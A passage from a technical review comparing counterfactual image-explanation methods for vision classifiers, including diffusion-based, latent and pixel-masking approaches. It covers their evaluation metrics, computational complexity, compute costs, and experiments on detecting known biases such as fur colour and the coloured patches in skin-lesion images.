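with both parts scaled to length 1. Their weights are 0.87 and 0.5, so a small step in this direction always raises the tested classifier's score. With this change, DVCE turned the ladybug into a visible weevil.

With this remedy, the part taken from the robust classifier may account for much of what a person sees, yet in a small step it has almost no effect on the tested classifier's score, because it is perpendicular to that classifier's gradient. *Back to the Feature* raises the same concern, that edits made with a robust helper may no longer reflect the tested classifier. For example, Augustin and colleagues used DVCE on three ordinary classifiers and saw that edits into "church" and "stupa" mostly changed roofs and towers. They took these to be the most important features for all three classifiers, but all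 three had the same robust helper, which could also explain the agreement.

### How researchers score counterfactual images

The flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier gives the chosen label. A high flip rate mostly shows that the search works, since methods like DiME repeat the edit with stronger guidance until the label changes.

To measure realism, most papers report the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A vision network computes features for the edited images and for real ones, and FID measures the distance between the two sets, so lower is better. An editor that changed nothing would score almost perfectly. A variant called sFID reduces this bias by splitting the real images in half, editing one half and comparing the results with the unedited half.

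Researchers measure closeness by the average pixel difference between the original and edited images or, for faces, by a face-recognition network's similarity score, which has a maximum of 1. To measure how much an edit changes besides the intended property, they use another network to label up to 40 attributes of each face, such as hair colour and makeup, and count how many labels change. They can also measure the error in parts of the image that were supposed to stay the same.

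Jeanneret and colleagues warn that a low count of changed attributes can mislead. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate smiling with makeup. A method that exposes this association will change both the smile and the makeup, and will score worse than a method that changes only the mouth. They propose measuring the "correlation difference" instead. For each attribute, this is the gap between how strongly it correlates with smiling in the labelled photographs and how strongly the two change together in the counterfactuals. The gaps are then added up. DiME changed 3.72 attributes on average and an older method, DiVE, changed 4.63, but their correlation differences were nearly equal, at 2.30 and 2.36.

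The correlation difference is also flawed, because it uses the correlations in the photographs as the standard, and a classifier may not rely on them. If a classifier ignores makeup, a faithful counterfactual leaves makeup unchanged, but that gives it a worse score.

### Confining the edit to part of the image

DiME lets the whole image change, including the background. RCSB, the method in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), allows changes only inside a region chosen beforehand. MaskDiME (Guo et al., February 2026) recomputes the region at every denoising step.

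MaskDiME ranks pixels by the size of the classifier's gradient and lets the top 5% change when the target is a smile, or the top 10% for age. It replaces all other pixels with those of the original photograph, with the matching amount of noise added. A smaller mask inside the first limits which changes appear in the clean image that the classifier receives. With single-step estimates and guidance eight times as strong, but no masks, every label changed and the FID was 15.94. Adding the masks lowered the FID to 0.71, compared with 3.17 for DiME.

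In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (August 2026) drop the gradual denoising. They argue that early, noisy steps allow large changes but spread them over the image, while late steps keep changes local but allow too little change. Their method adds noise once, to a fixed level of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then adjusts the noisy image up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a flow model predicts the clean image in one step. The method stops as soon as the classifier's probability for the new label reaches 0.85.

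Changing the noise level confirmed the trade-off. On high-resolution photographs of celebrities, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the share of labels changed from 87.3% to 99.9%, but also raised the FID from 1.98 to 12.6 and the number of changed attributes from 1.22 to 2.20. Stopping early lowered the FID, which was 3.47 without it because the search kept altering faces that the classifier already labelled as intended.

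### Guidance in a compressed latent space

All the methods so far adjust pixels. A latent method instead compresses the photograph with the encoder of a VAE, adds and removes noise in the compressed code, and decodes the result. This takes less computation, but the VAE itself alters the image slightly, even where no change was intended. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a saliency method to pick the region to edit and needs no robust helper. Its method, ECED, adjusts the decoder separately for each photograph to keep the background intact.

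CLEAR (October 2026), by the team behind FiRe, simply copies the original pixels back outside the edited region. It also deals with a conflict between the generator and the classifier. In a flow model, the generator gives a direction of travel at each moment, from noise towards a natural image, and the classifier's gradient may point partly the other way. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, split the classifier's push into a part along the generator's direction and a part perpendicular to it. They keep the perpendicular part. If the other part opposes the generator, they reduce it by the fraction

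β = −cos(angle between the two directions) / 0.5

up to a maximum of 1. If the cosine is −0.1, β is 0.2 and 80% of the opposing part remains. Across five tasks, CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of it. Keeping all of it doubled the FID for smiles, from 2.18 to 4.47, and removing all of it lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%.

The following results are for adding or removing a smile in the high-resolution celebrity photographs. The papers used the same classifier and test procedure.

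| Method | Space | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Correlation difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiME | Pixels | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.82 |
| RCSB | Pixels | 98.9% | 3.04 | 20.0 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 3.22 |
| MaskDiME | Pixels | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.67 |
| FiRe | Pixels | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 2.58 |
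| ECED | Latent | Not given | 7.56 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 5.08 |
| CLEAR | Latent | 99.6% | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 2.28 |

Latent methods thus now match pixel methods on this task. DiME is last on every measure except the correlation difference, where it is best. Guo and colleagues suggest that confining edits to a region raises the correlation difference. We can't tell from the table whether the local methods missed features that the classifier uses elsewhere in the face or DiME changed features that the classifier ignores.

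Turning one ImageNet class into another is harder. DiME changed no labels between sorrel horses and zebras, and DVCE changed 57.8%. MaskDiME and CLEAR both changed over 99%, with FIDs of 32.5 and 24.3. RCSB changed 94.7% and had a much better FID of 8.0.

### Why a compressed code is not a list of factors

These methods edit a short code, but in CLEAR that code is more like a coarser set of pixels than a list of meaningful properties. CLEAR's VAE was trained to compress and reconstruct images, which doesn't require each coordinate to control a separate factor. The code is a grid of 32 by 32 cells with four numbers in each, and each cell mainly describes one patch of the picture. A smile involves many cells, and the numbers in a single cell near the mouth depend on skin colour and lighting as well as expression.

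*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025) starts from this problem. It describes the code of a handwritten digit as a mixture of class information (which digit it is) and everything else (the handwriting style). In an ordinary latent space the two share coordinates, so an edit that turns an 8 into a 6 tends to change the style too.

LeapFactual separates class information from the rest of the image's information with a flow model that connects the VAE's codes to random noise and receives the classifier's label as an extra input. Because the label supplies the class, the noise only has to store the rest. To make a counterfactual, the method runs the flow backwards with the current label, which removes class information, and then forwards with the new label, which adds the new class. It repeats this in many small "leaps" until the classifier's label changes.

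On handwritten digits, the classifier gave the intended label to 98.7% of LeapFactual's images, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the same VAE's latent space and 94.2% for a generator that takes the label as an input. LeapFactual also preserved style better than the gradient search, with an average relative error in stroke thickness of 0.08 compared with 0.17. Since it needs only labels and no gradient, it could also explain a person's decisions. Cao and colleagues tried this with the image-and-text model CLIP in place of a human judge of smiles. Five leaps changed 70.6% of the labels, and twenty changed 99.3%.

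However, LeapFactual separates out everything correlated with the label, whether or not the classifier uses it. In the earlier experiment with coloured bars, 90% of the horizontal bars were red, but the network ignored colour. A flow model trained on that network's labels would learn that "horizontal" images are mostly red, and would probably change a bar's colour when rotating it.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (July 2026) introduces C-VCE, which builds named factors into the generator. A layer halfway through the denoising network must predict a list of concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", and the rest of the network uses this list. A user can steer the image by overwriting an entry. C-VCE altered pixels about 31% less than a latent version of DVCE when adding smiles, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images instead of 3.8%, but it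 changed slightly fewer labels (97.9% instead of 99.8%).

These concepts have names because people labelled them in the training photographs. The concept layer determines the content of the edit, and an outside classifier's gradient determines only where the edit may go, so the image shows what the generator has learned about smiling.

### What a flipped label proves

When the classifier labels the original "not smiling" and the edited image "smiling", the difference between the two images caused the change, but that difference may include several properties. In the standard celebrity collection, DiME's edits for smiles changed 3.72 attributes on average, MaskDiME's 2.78 and FiRe's 1.71. If an edit adds both a smile and smoother skin, we can't tell from the changed label alone which of them mattered.

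Confining the edit to one region narrows down what flipped the label. FiRe and CLEAR restore the original pixels outside the final region, so changing the pixels inside it was enough to flip the label. Zeng and colleagues concede that CLEAR's perfect score for an unchanged background follows from this copying and doesn't show that the region was the right one. Researchers also choose the region's size. If a classifier uses both the mouth and the hair, an edit limited to 5% of the pixels may flip the label by changing the mouth alone, and the tester won't learn that the classifier also uses the hair. Inside the region, lips, teeth and cheeks still change together. A tester could paste parts of the original back one at a time to see which changes the new label depends on.

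### Changes that come from the generator

In DiME's experiment, adding noise to images and removing it again changed 8.6% of the labels, even without guidance from the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues more generally that it is hard to tell whether a generated counterfactual reflects the classifier, the generator's learned model of images, or a flaw in the search. Its method therefore builds counterfactuals from sufficient pixel sets, without training a generator.

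Augustin and colleagues guard against this bias by using a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that only the classifiers can introduce features of the new class. But even without labels, a generator learns which properties occur together. CLEAR gives these learned associations more influence by weakening the classifier's guidance wherever it opposes the generator. This makes the images more natural, but if a classifier relies on something unnatural, such as a watermark, the guidance to change that feature is the most likely to be weakened.

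C-VCE shows how the generator can determine the result. In one experiment, the task was to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is rare in the celebrity photographs. The latent version of DVCE obtained the label "beard" for 74.8% of the faces, often by pasting on unconvincing facial hair. C-VCE obtained it for 1.3%, because its generator mostly left the faces as they were. The paper presents this as an advantage, since the images preserve the correlations in the data. For a causal test it is a serious weakness, because a tester who looked only at the labels might conclude that beards had no effect when no beard had appeared. Parafita and Vitrià rejected older face editors partly because of this weakness.

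### Adversarial changes that survive denoising

The weevil that still looked like a ladybug shows that a diffusion model does not reliably filter out adversarial changes. Flip rates can't detect these changes, because they are measured with the classifier being fooled. In a comparison that used a robust classifier, Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge the images. Participants saw a meaningful change towards the new class in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% for an earlier method that optimises pixels directly. They considered only 34.7% of DVCE's images realistic.

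Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the human judges with a committee of other classifiers trained on the same photographs. If these also assign the edited image to the new class, the edit probably does more than exploit a quirk of one network. But the committee may share the tested classifier's shortcuts, so their agreement is not conclusive. The committee may also disagree because the tested classifier relies on a cue the others do not use, which is exactly what an explanation should reveal.

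Väth and colleagues also ran DVCE, with its robust helper, on a network with random weights. None of the labels changed to the intended class, compared with 84% to 99% for five trained classifiers. The flip rate therefore detects the extreme case in which all the guidance comes from the helper, but it would not detect a case in which the tested classifier contributes an invisible pattern and the helper contributes the visible change.

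People can check an edit themselves when its target is a visible object. Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on chest X-rays by using it to remove pacemakers. All the labels changed, and the FID was 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME and 51.7 for DiME. In the examples, the pacemaker was gone and the surrounding anatomy remained.

Cao and colleagues also tested counterfactuals by using them as training data. They trained a weak classifier on a fifth of a collection of galaxy images, and it reached 81.1% accuracy. They then made counterfactuals of each training image for every other class, labelled them with the intended class and added them to the training set, which lowered accuracy to 79.7%. Many of these images had evidently crossed the weak classifier's boundary without becoming good examples of the new class. When the researchers used the flow to add more of the new class after the classifier's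 label had changed, training on the resulting images raised accuracy to 82.4%.

Cao and colleagues call the images with the extra push "reliable", and they are reliable as pictures of galaxies. They explain the weak classifier less directly, because they include changes that were not needed to switch its label. The images that stopped at the boundary made poor training data, but they show more closely how small a change was enough to switch the classifier's mistaken classification of a galaxy.

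## The computing cost of pixel and latent interventions

Masking part of a photograph takes one run of the classifier. Redrawing the photograph with a latent factor changed also takes at least one run of a generator, which must first be trained. A single pixel intervention therefore takes less computation, but an explanation usually requires a search, and the number of interventions can affect the total far more than the computation each one takes.

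### Why nobody can search all the masks

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 50,176 ways to mask it. Even if the image were cut into only 40 pieces, a classifier that handled 1,000 masked images a second would take 35 years to try every mask.

Chockler and colleagues prove that an algorithm is unlikely to avoid trying every subset of pixels, even for the smaller task of checking a proposed explanation. The tester must decide whether a given set of pixels is sufficient for the label and whether it is minimal. One run of the classifier, with filler over the rest of the image, shows whether the set is sufficient. Minimality is harder to check because a set of 1,000 pixels has 2 to the power 1,000 subsets, and any of them might also produce the label.

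In technical terms, the problem is "co-NP-complete". It belongs to the class co-NP because a wrong "yes" is easy to expose: a sceptic only has to produce one smaller set that keeps the label, and one run of the classifier confirms it. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in the class. To prove this, Chockler and colleagues start from a problem already known to be that hard, which is to decide whether a logical formula is false however one sets its variables to true or false. They turn the formula into an imaginary classifier with one pixel per variable, where a visible pixel means "true" and a masked one means "false". This classifier returns the label in two cases:

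- some pixel is masked and the formula is true
- every pixel is visible and the formula is false

If the formula is never true, only the complete image gets the label, so the set of all pixels is a minimal sufficient set. If some partly masked image makes the formula true, that image gets the label, so the full set is not minimal. If only the complete image makes the formula true, the complete image doesn't get the label, so the full set is not sufficient. A fast way to check explanations would therefore also quickly recognise formulas that are never true. No such method exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

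The difficulty arises because a classifier can lose a label when more of the image becomes visible, as a real network did with Kelly and Chockler's ladybug. If this never happened, a tester could check a set of 1,000 pixels in 1,000 runs by masking them one at a time. The theorem concerns the worst case, so some photographs may still be easy to check.

### How pixels compare with causes in general

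Under Halpern's definition of actual cause, which the pixel account uses, deciding whether something is a cause in an arbitrary causal model is DP-complete. A DP problem combines an NP question, where a correct "yes" is easy to confirm, with a co-NP question, where a correct "no" is easy to confirm. For example, showing that the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten members requires finding a group of ten and ruling out any group of eleven.

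The general problem takes more work because a tester must find which facts to hold fixed, such as the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. Masking one pixel doesn't change another, so pixel tests don't need this search. The difference is greatest for a single variable. A tester can check whether one pixel is an explanation by running the classifier once or twice, while the same problem for one variable in a general model is NP-complete.

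Earlier definitions of actual causality gave different results, some of them harder. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, worked out how much a small change in the definition matters:

| Problem | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Is this pixel set a minimal sufficient set? | co-NP-complete |
| Actual cause, Halpern's 2015 definition | DP-complete |
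| Actual cause, 2001 definition, variables with two values | NP-complete |
| Actual cause, 2001 definition, variables with any number of values | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Actual cause, 2005 definition | D₂ᴾ-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP because checking a proposed answer can require solving a co-NP problem. A D₂ᴾ problem combines one Σ₂ᴾ problem with the complement of another, as a DP problem does with NP problems. The ranking matters little to someone explaining how a photograph was classified, because exact methods for all five problems can take exponential time.

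### How many runs ReX needs

ReX avoids the exponential search by giving up the guarantee that its answer is minimal. Chockler and colleagues prove that it runs the classifier O(2^s n N) times, where s is the number of superpixels in each cut, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of random starts. The O means the bound ignores constant factors.

The bound follows from the search procedure. Each cut produces s superpixels, which can be visible or masked in 2^s combinations. By default, ReX cuts further into only the smallest combination that keeps the label. In the worst case, it cuts until every piece is a single pixel, which takes fewer than n cuts because each cut adds at least one piece. One start therefore takes fewer than 2^s × n runs, and N starts take fewer than 2^s × n × N. Revealing the pixels in order at the end adds at most n runs.

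With four superpixels, 50,176 pixels and 20 starts, 2^s × n × N is about 16 million runs, but an actual search should need far fewer. If every cut were even and one superpixel always kept the label, seven cuts would reduce the image to pieces of about three pixels, below the size at which ReX stops. At 14 runs per cut, seven cuts from each of 20 starts would take 1,960 runs. The search takes more runs when several superpixels are needed together to keep the label.

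The bound also explains why ReX uses so few superpixels. Four superpixels give 15 combinations with at least one visible, which usually fit into one batch on the graphics processor (GPU), while ten would give 1,023. The number of pixels affects the bound less, since doubling an image's width and height only quadruples it.

### Measured times for pixel methods

Chockler and colleagues timed all their programs on a server with an Nvidia A40 GPU, using the same classifiers and images. ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds to produce a map, and RISE took about 10. Methods that use the network's gradients took about 3 seconds, except Grad-CAM, which was almost instantaneous. The paper doesn't give the size of the classifiers' input images.

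The gap narrows when the tester wants a sufficient set as well as a map. Finding the set raised ReX's total to about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM's to about 4. A diffuse map slows this step because the program must reveal more pixels before the label returns. The average shares reported earlier for ResNet50 on ImageNet amount to about 1,700 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph with ReX's maps and about 33,500 with KernelSHAP's.

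Chockler and colleagues conclude from these times that ReX involves little trade-off between quality and computing time. That is fair for the default settings, but the computing time depends heavily on the settings. Using 100 starts, which gave the clearest map of the bus, should take about five times as long as using the default 20.

The choice of filler affects the amount of computation even more. Painting a region grey takes almost no computation, but filling it with an inpainter means running a generator for every mask. If a diffusion model needed 50 network evaluations per image, filling 1,960 masks would take about 98,000 evaluations. Realistic fillings therefore remove much of the computational advantage of pixel interventions.

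### Training, encoding and drawing

The cost of a test that uses a generator has separate parts:

total = training + images × [encoding + changes × (drawing + classifier run)]

A method may need training once per collection of images or once per classifier. FiRe needs one flow model per collection. Training on four AMD MI250X GPUs took Zeng and colleagues 20.4 hours for the standard celebrity photographs (128 by 128 pixels), 12.0 hours for the high-resolution ones (256 by 256) and 8.5 hours for chest X-rays (512 by 512). The largest images took the least time, so resolution alone does not determine training time. Training the flow model does not involve the classifier, so testers can reuse the model for any classifier of similar images, as Zeng and colleagues did for the smile and age tasks.

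StylEx trains its generator together with the classifier, so each new classifier needs a new GAN. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, count this among its main drawbacks. A hospital comparing ten classifiers of the same scans would need ten training runs with StylEx but only one with FiRe. The method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also needs a new training run for each classifier, and each training step in their digit experiment drew 2,500 images to estimate the information flow.

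Cao and colleagues criticise generators that take the classifier's label as an input because each new classifier requires training a new generator. Their own method, LeapFactual, can use an existing image generator, but its flow model also learns from the classifier's labels, so a new classifier still requires training a new flow. This may take only modest computation when the latent code is short. For faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, they trained the flow on the latent codes of 20,000 generated images and left the image generator unchanged.

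Cao and colleagues warn that the flow model needs significantly more computation as the dimension of the latent space increases, and they name diffusion models and normalizing flows as problem cases. CLEAR's compressed code has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers. A diffusion model that works directly on the pixels of a 128 by 128 colour image has a latent space of 49,152 numbers, as many as the image itself.

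A VAE can encode a photograph with a single run of its encoder, but a plain GAN requires a search for a latent code that reproduces the photograph. DiME and FiRe only add noise to the photograph, which doesn't require running a network.

### From 1,800 generator runs to 15

Generating images was the main computational burden in early diffusion methods. Jeanneret and colleagues say DiME runs the diffusion model about 1,800 times for a single explanation. This number follows from the method's 60 denoising steps. After each one, DiME runs the rest of the denoising process to get a clean image for the classifier. This adds 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770 runs to the 60 main steps, for a total of 1,830. If the label doesn't change, DiME starts again with stronger guidance, up to three attempts in all, so one explanation can take about 5,500 runs.

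The inner runs make the computation grow with the square of the number of steps. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* repeats the figure of 1,800 and points to DVCE as a method that avoids it by following a single denoising run. FastDiME and MaskDiME also estimate the clean image in one step, so their computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps, with at most about 120 runs per attempt for 60 steps.

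Guo and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 celebrity photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, using an Nvidia V100 GPU. MaskDiME was more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, which implies that FastDiME was at least 12 times as fast as DiME. The one-step estimate explains much of MaskDiME's speedup, but MaskDiME also had to retry with stronger guidance less often. RCSB used about ten times as much GPU memory as MaskDiME.

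FiRe reduces the count again, to at most 15 runs of its flow model per photograph, and over 99% of its successful edits finish within 10 runs. The classifier now accounts for most of the runs, because FiRe computes gradients for 20 slightly altered copies of the image at every update to decide where to edit. Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on faces of the same size, and it made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME and with an eighth of the arithmetic operations. They ran all the methods on the same hardware but do not name the GPU.

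LeapFactual's running time depends on the number of leaps, since at every leap it moves the code through the flow twice, draws an image and runs the classifier. It used 5 to 20 leaps for the faces, but the galaxy experiment allowed up to 250. Smaller leaps locate more precisely the point where the label changes, but the search takes longer.

### A budget for one image and for 10,000

The following compute budget is based on the measured times. The ReX row comes from a different GPU, with different images and classifiers, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two rows. Those two come from the same test, in which the programs processed five faces at a time.

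| Method | Training needed first | One image | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReX, including the sufficient set | None | 6 seconds | 16.7 hours |
| MaskDiME, with an existing diffusion model | None | 1.1 seconds | 3.2 hours |
| FiRe | 20.4 hours on four GPUs | 0.4 seconds | 1.1 hours |

For one image, training takes up nearly all of FiRe's computing time. For 10,000 images, the total is 21.5 hours, and training still accounts for 95% of it. FiRe saves about 0.76 seconds per image compared with MaskDiME, so it would take about 96,000 images to make up for the 20.4 hours of training. The number rises to nearly 400,000 if we count each training GPU's hours separately and assume that generating images takes one GPU. These estimates are rough because Zeng and colleagues may have used different hardware for training and timing.

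The calculation changes if no suitable diffusion model exists. Guo and colleagues call MaskDiME "training-free" because they reused models that others had trained on faces, street scenes and ImageNet. Someone with an unusual kind of microscope image would have to train a generator for either method. If the two training runs took about as much computing as each other, FiRe would use less in total from the first image onward.

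### Searching a short list of factors

A counterfactual search makes one edit and stops when the label changes, but measuring each factor's effect requires generating many versions of the same photograph. With seven latent factors and five settings of each, changing one factor at a time takes 7 × 5 = 35 images, and trying every combination takes 5⁷ = 78,125.

If each drawing took a tenth of a second, the 35 drawings would take 3.5 seconds and the full set of 78,125 just over two hours. For 10,000 photographs, 35 drawings each would take about 10 hours, and the full sets about two and a half years. A diffusion model that needs 50 network evaluations per image would raise the number of evaluations for one photograph's full set from 78,125 to 3.9 million.

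The design that needs less computing can miss a factor when another factor is enough to produce the label by itself. A compromise is to test every pair of factors. Seven factors form 21 pairs with 25 combinations of settings each, which makes 525 drawings.

A tester can search every combination of seven factors for one image, which is impossible for 50,176 pixels. If each factor either keeps its original value or takes one fixed alternative, 128 images are enough to find a minimal sufficient set of factors. The co-NP theorem also applies to factors, but it doesn't limit the search in practice when there are only seven. It matters again as the number of factors grows. For example, 20 factors with five settings each have about 95 trillion combinations.

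### Changing the code without drawing an image

One can also avoid the generator. Baia and Cavallaro's program, DeX, explains a classifier that labels photographs as private or public. The classifier's input is an embedding from a model that puts images and text in the same space. DeX uses two language models to describe the photograph and reduce the description to short tags, such as "woman" or "license". It then subtracts the direction for a tag from the embedding and runs the classifier on the result.

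DeX tries every combination of up to three tags, so ten tags give 175 combinations. Each requires only a subtraction and a run of the small classifier, with no new training. But the subtraction only approximates removing an object. Baia and Cavallaro tested the arithmetic on text by comparing the embedding of two or three joined concepts with the sum of their separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.61 for pairs and 0.53 for triplets, while synonyms of "car" averaged 0.35.

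DeX also produces no image that a person could inspect to see what changed. This is a risk because, in the fireboat experiment described earlier, most of the label changes predicted from embeddings disappeared when the researchers produced the images and ran the real classifier on them.

### Which claims of cheapness hold

Latent methods have far fewer interventions to try, however training is counted. For a handful of images, though, the whole test takes less compute only if a suitable generator already exists. MaskDiME and FiRe both speed up image generation. But if MaskDiME can reuse an existing diffusion model, FiRe must edit roughly 100,000 images, for one classifier or several, before its faster generation makes up for its 20 hours of training. Methods that train a generator for each classifier can spread the training time over many images but not over many classifiers.

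Pixel methods need no training, and with a plain filler they take little computation per image. Their total computation grows in proportion to the number of images. With enough images, a generator could make up for the computation used to train it, but the published times come from setups too different to show how many images that would take.

Even a fair timing on one machine would compare methods that produce different results. In 6 seconds, ReX finds a set of pixels that is enough for the label the classifier has already given. FiRe takes 0.4 seconds to produce a changed image with another label, and the 35 drawings give an estimate of each factor's effect. A doctor who wants to know which part of one scan is enough for the label "tumour" has no reason to train a generator. But masking more regions would not be enough to find out whether the same classifier responds to signs of a patient's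 age throughout the brain, however little computing each mask took.

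## Direct comparisons on biased classifiers and with human users

Saliency maps, concepts and counterfactual images give different kinds of information about a classifier, so researchers need a common task to compare them. They can train a classifier with a known bias and see which method reveals it, or show people the explanations and test what they learn about the classifier.

### Changing one property by degrees

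Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, work with known biases. Their method changes one property of a photograph in many small steps and measures how much the classifier's output moves. For fur colour, they give a diffusion-based image editor the instruction "change the fur color to black" and control how strongly it obeys. At each denoising step, the editor estimates the noise once without the instruction and once with it, then combines the two estimates:

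noise = without + s × (with − without)

A larger s makes the editor follow the instruction more closely. Raising s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15 gave about 90 versions of one dog, with darker and darker fur. The classifier's output changes along this series, and the score is the average size of its slope:

score = average over all versions of |slope of the output|

A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. With only two versions of the image, the score is the absolute difference between the two outputs, so it extends the causal concept effect to gradual changes in a single image.

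The intermediate steps matter when an effect reverses, as with the classifier that accepted only medium-sized screws. In Penzel and Denzler's example, grey hair raises a classifier's age estimate for a young person, but white hair lowers it again, because some young people bleach their hair. If the score for "old" at five stages were 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, comparing the first and last stages would show no effect, although every step changed the score by 0.3.

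Random fluctuations in the output can also produce a high score. To rule this out, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and recompute the score each time. A steady trend moves in small steps, and shuffling puts distant values next to each other, so almost every shuffled series gets a higher score than the real one. If the outputs are noise, shuffling makes little difference. A significant result therefore means that the outputs follow the order of the edit, but not necessarily that the effect is large.

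### Fur colour and coloured patches

For the first experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. The classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs learned the bias. It was right 93.9% of the time on new images with the same bias but only 45.8% when the colours were reversed.

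They then darkened the fur of a light dog. Both biased classifiers changed their labels, in opposite directions, while the unbiased one still labeled it "dog". The scores separated the three classifiers much less clearly than the labels did, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Dark fur had also raised the unbiased classifier's "cat" output, but not enough to change the label. The score also omits the sign of the slope, so two classifiers with opposite biases got nearly the same number. A tester has to look at the plotted outputs to see the direction of the bias.

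The contrast was clearer over many images. When the editor lightened all the dark cats in the test set, the average score was 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier, 0.0047 for the dark-cats classifier and 0.0031 for the dark-dogs classifier.

The editor was less reliable with backgrounds. When prompted to darken or brighten only the background, it sometimes changed the animal instead, or replaced it with a different one. Penzel and Denzler therefore also changed the brightness directly, most strongly near the edges of the image. On average, this did not change any classifier's label, but every effect passed the shuffle test, including one with a score of 0.00004.

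The second experiment tested a bias found in real medical data. Skin lesion classifiers learn to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Some of the images in a large public archive come from a study of children in which researchers stuck coloured patches next to healthy moles, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Penzel and Denzler trained four kinds of network with and without these images, then gradually blended patches into photographs of melanomas.

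| Network | Score after training without patches | Score after training with patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

The patches made all three biased convolutional networks classify the average melanoma as harmless. They shifted the output of the biased transformer, ViT-B/16, in the same direction, but not across the threshold. ViT-B/16 also lost the least accuracy of the biased networks when tested on images without patches, which fits its lower score.

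### Was the contest with saliency maps fair?

Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their score and six pixel methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion with a sliding grey patch, predicted whether an edit would change the classifier's label. Saliency maps don't predict label changes, so they used the mean squared difference between the maps from before and after the edit. For every method, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

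| Classifier | Property score | Best pixel method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats and dogs, unbiased | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Cats and dogs, dark-cats bias | 84.3% | 67.7% |
| Cats and dogs, dark-dogs bias | 82.2% | 67.1% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet18 | 95.5% | 80.0% |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 94.3% | 79.0% |
| Skin lesions, ConvNeXt-S | 92.9% | 78.0% |
| Skin lesions, ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 80.3% |

On the unbiased classifier, all six pixel methods scored between 84.7% and 84.8%. The methods themselves probably contributed little to these scores, since a threshold that always predicts "no change" would score equally well if about 85% of the edits did not change the label.

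The large gaps on the biased classifiers are hard to interpret because the property score comes from the classifier's outputs along the same edit whose effect it predicts. Anyone with those outputs can always tell whether the label changes by comparing the first label with the last. The property score falls short of 100% because it keeps the size of the changes but discards the starting point. An output that falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.55 gets a high score without crossing 0.5, while one that falls from 0.55 to 0.45 gets a low score but changes the label.

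The pixel methods also had access to the edited image, but only through a measure they weren't designed for. The comparison would have been more informative if it had included the difference between the outputs before and after the edit. In You's experiment with swapped backgrounds, that difference identified changed predictions slightly better than a more elaborate score did.

The test does support the narrower point that a change in a saliency map is a poor guide to a change in the label. For the dog, most of the maps highlighted the head, so they did not show whether fur colour, the ears or the head's shape mattered. Penzel and Denzler present their score as a complement to saliency maps, not a replacement.

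The skin-lesion results also provide no evidence in favour of generators, because the experimenters cut the patches out of other photographs and pasted them in, which is a pixel intervention. The score's lead of about 15 points there comes from choosing the right property in advance and measuring the classifier's response to it.

The same score works with edits from any source. In another test, Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and used CLIP, the image-and-text model, to measure how well each view matched the animal's name. The match was best from the side and worst from the front or back. Because the views came from rotating the toys and not from an image editor, there was no doubt about what had changed.

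*A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) makes the blood vessels in eye scans gradually more twisted. In three example scans, the strongest change raised two classifiers' probability of diabetic eye disease from below 0.17 to above 0.93. The paper checks for artefacts with Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted the twisted vessels. This is weak evidence against artefacts, because an artefact of redrawing a vessel would probably lie along the vessel too.

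### Properties that nobody thought to test

Penzel and Denzler's method needs a property to test. If nobody suspects the coloured patches, nobody will paste one in.

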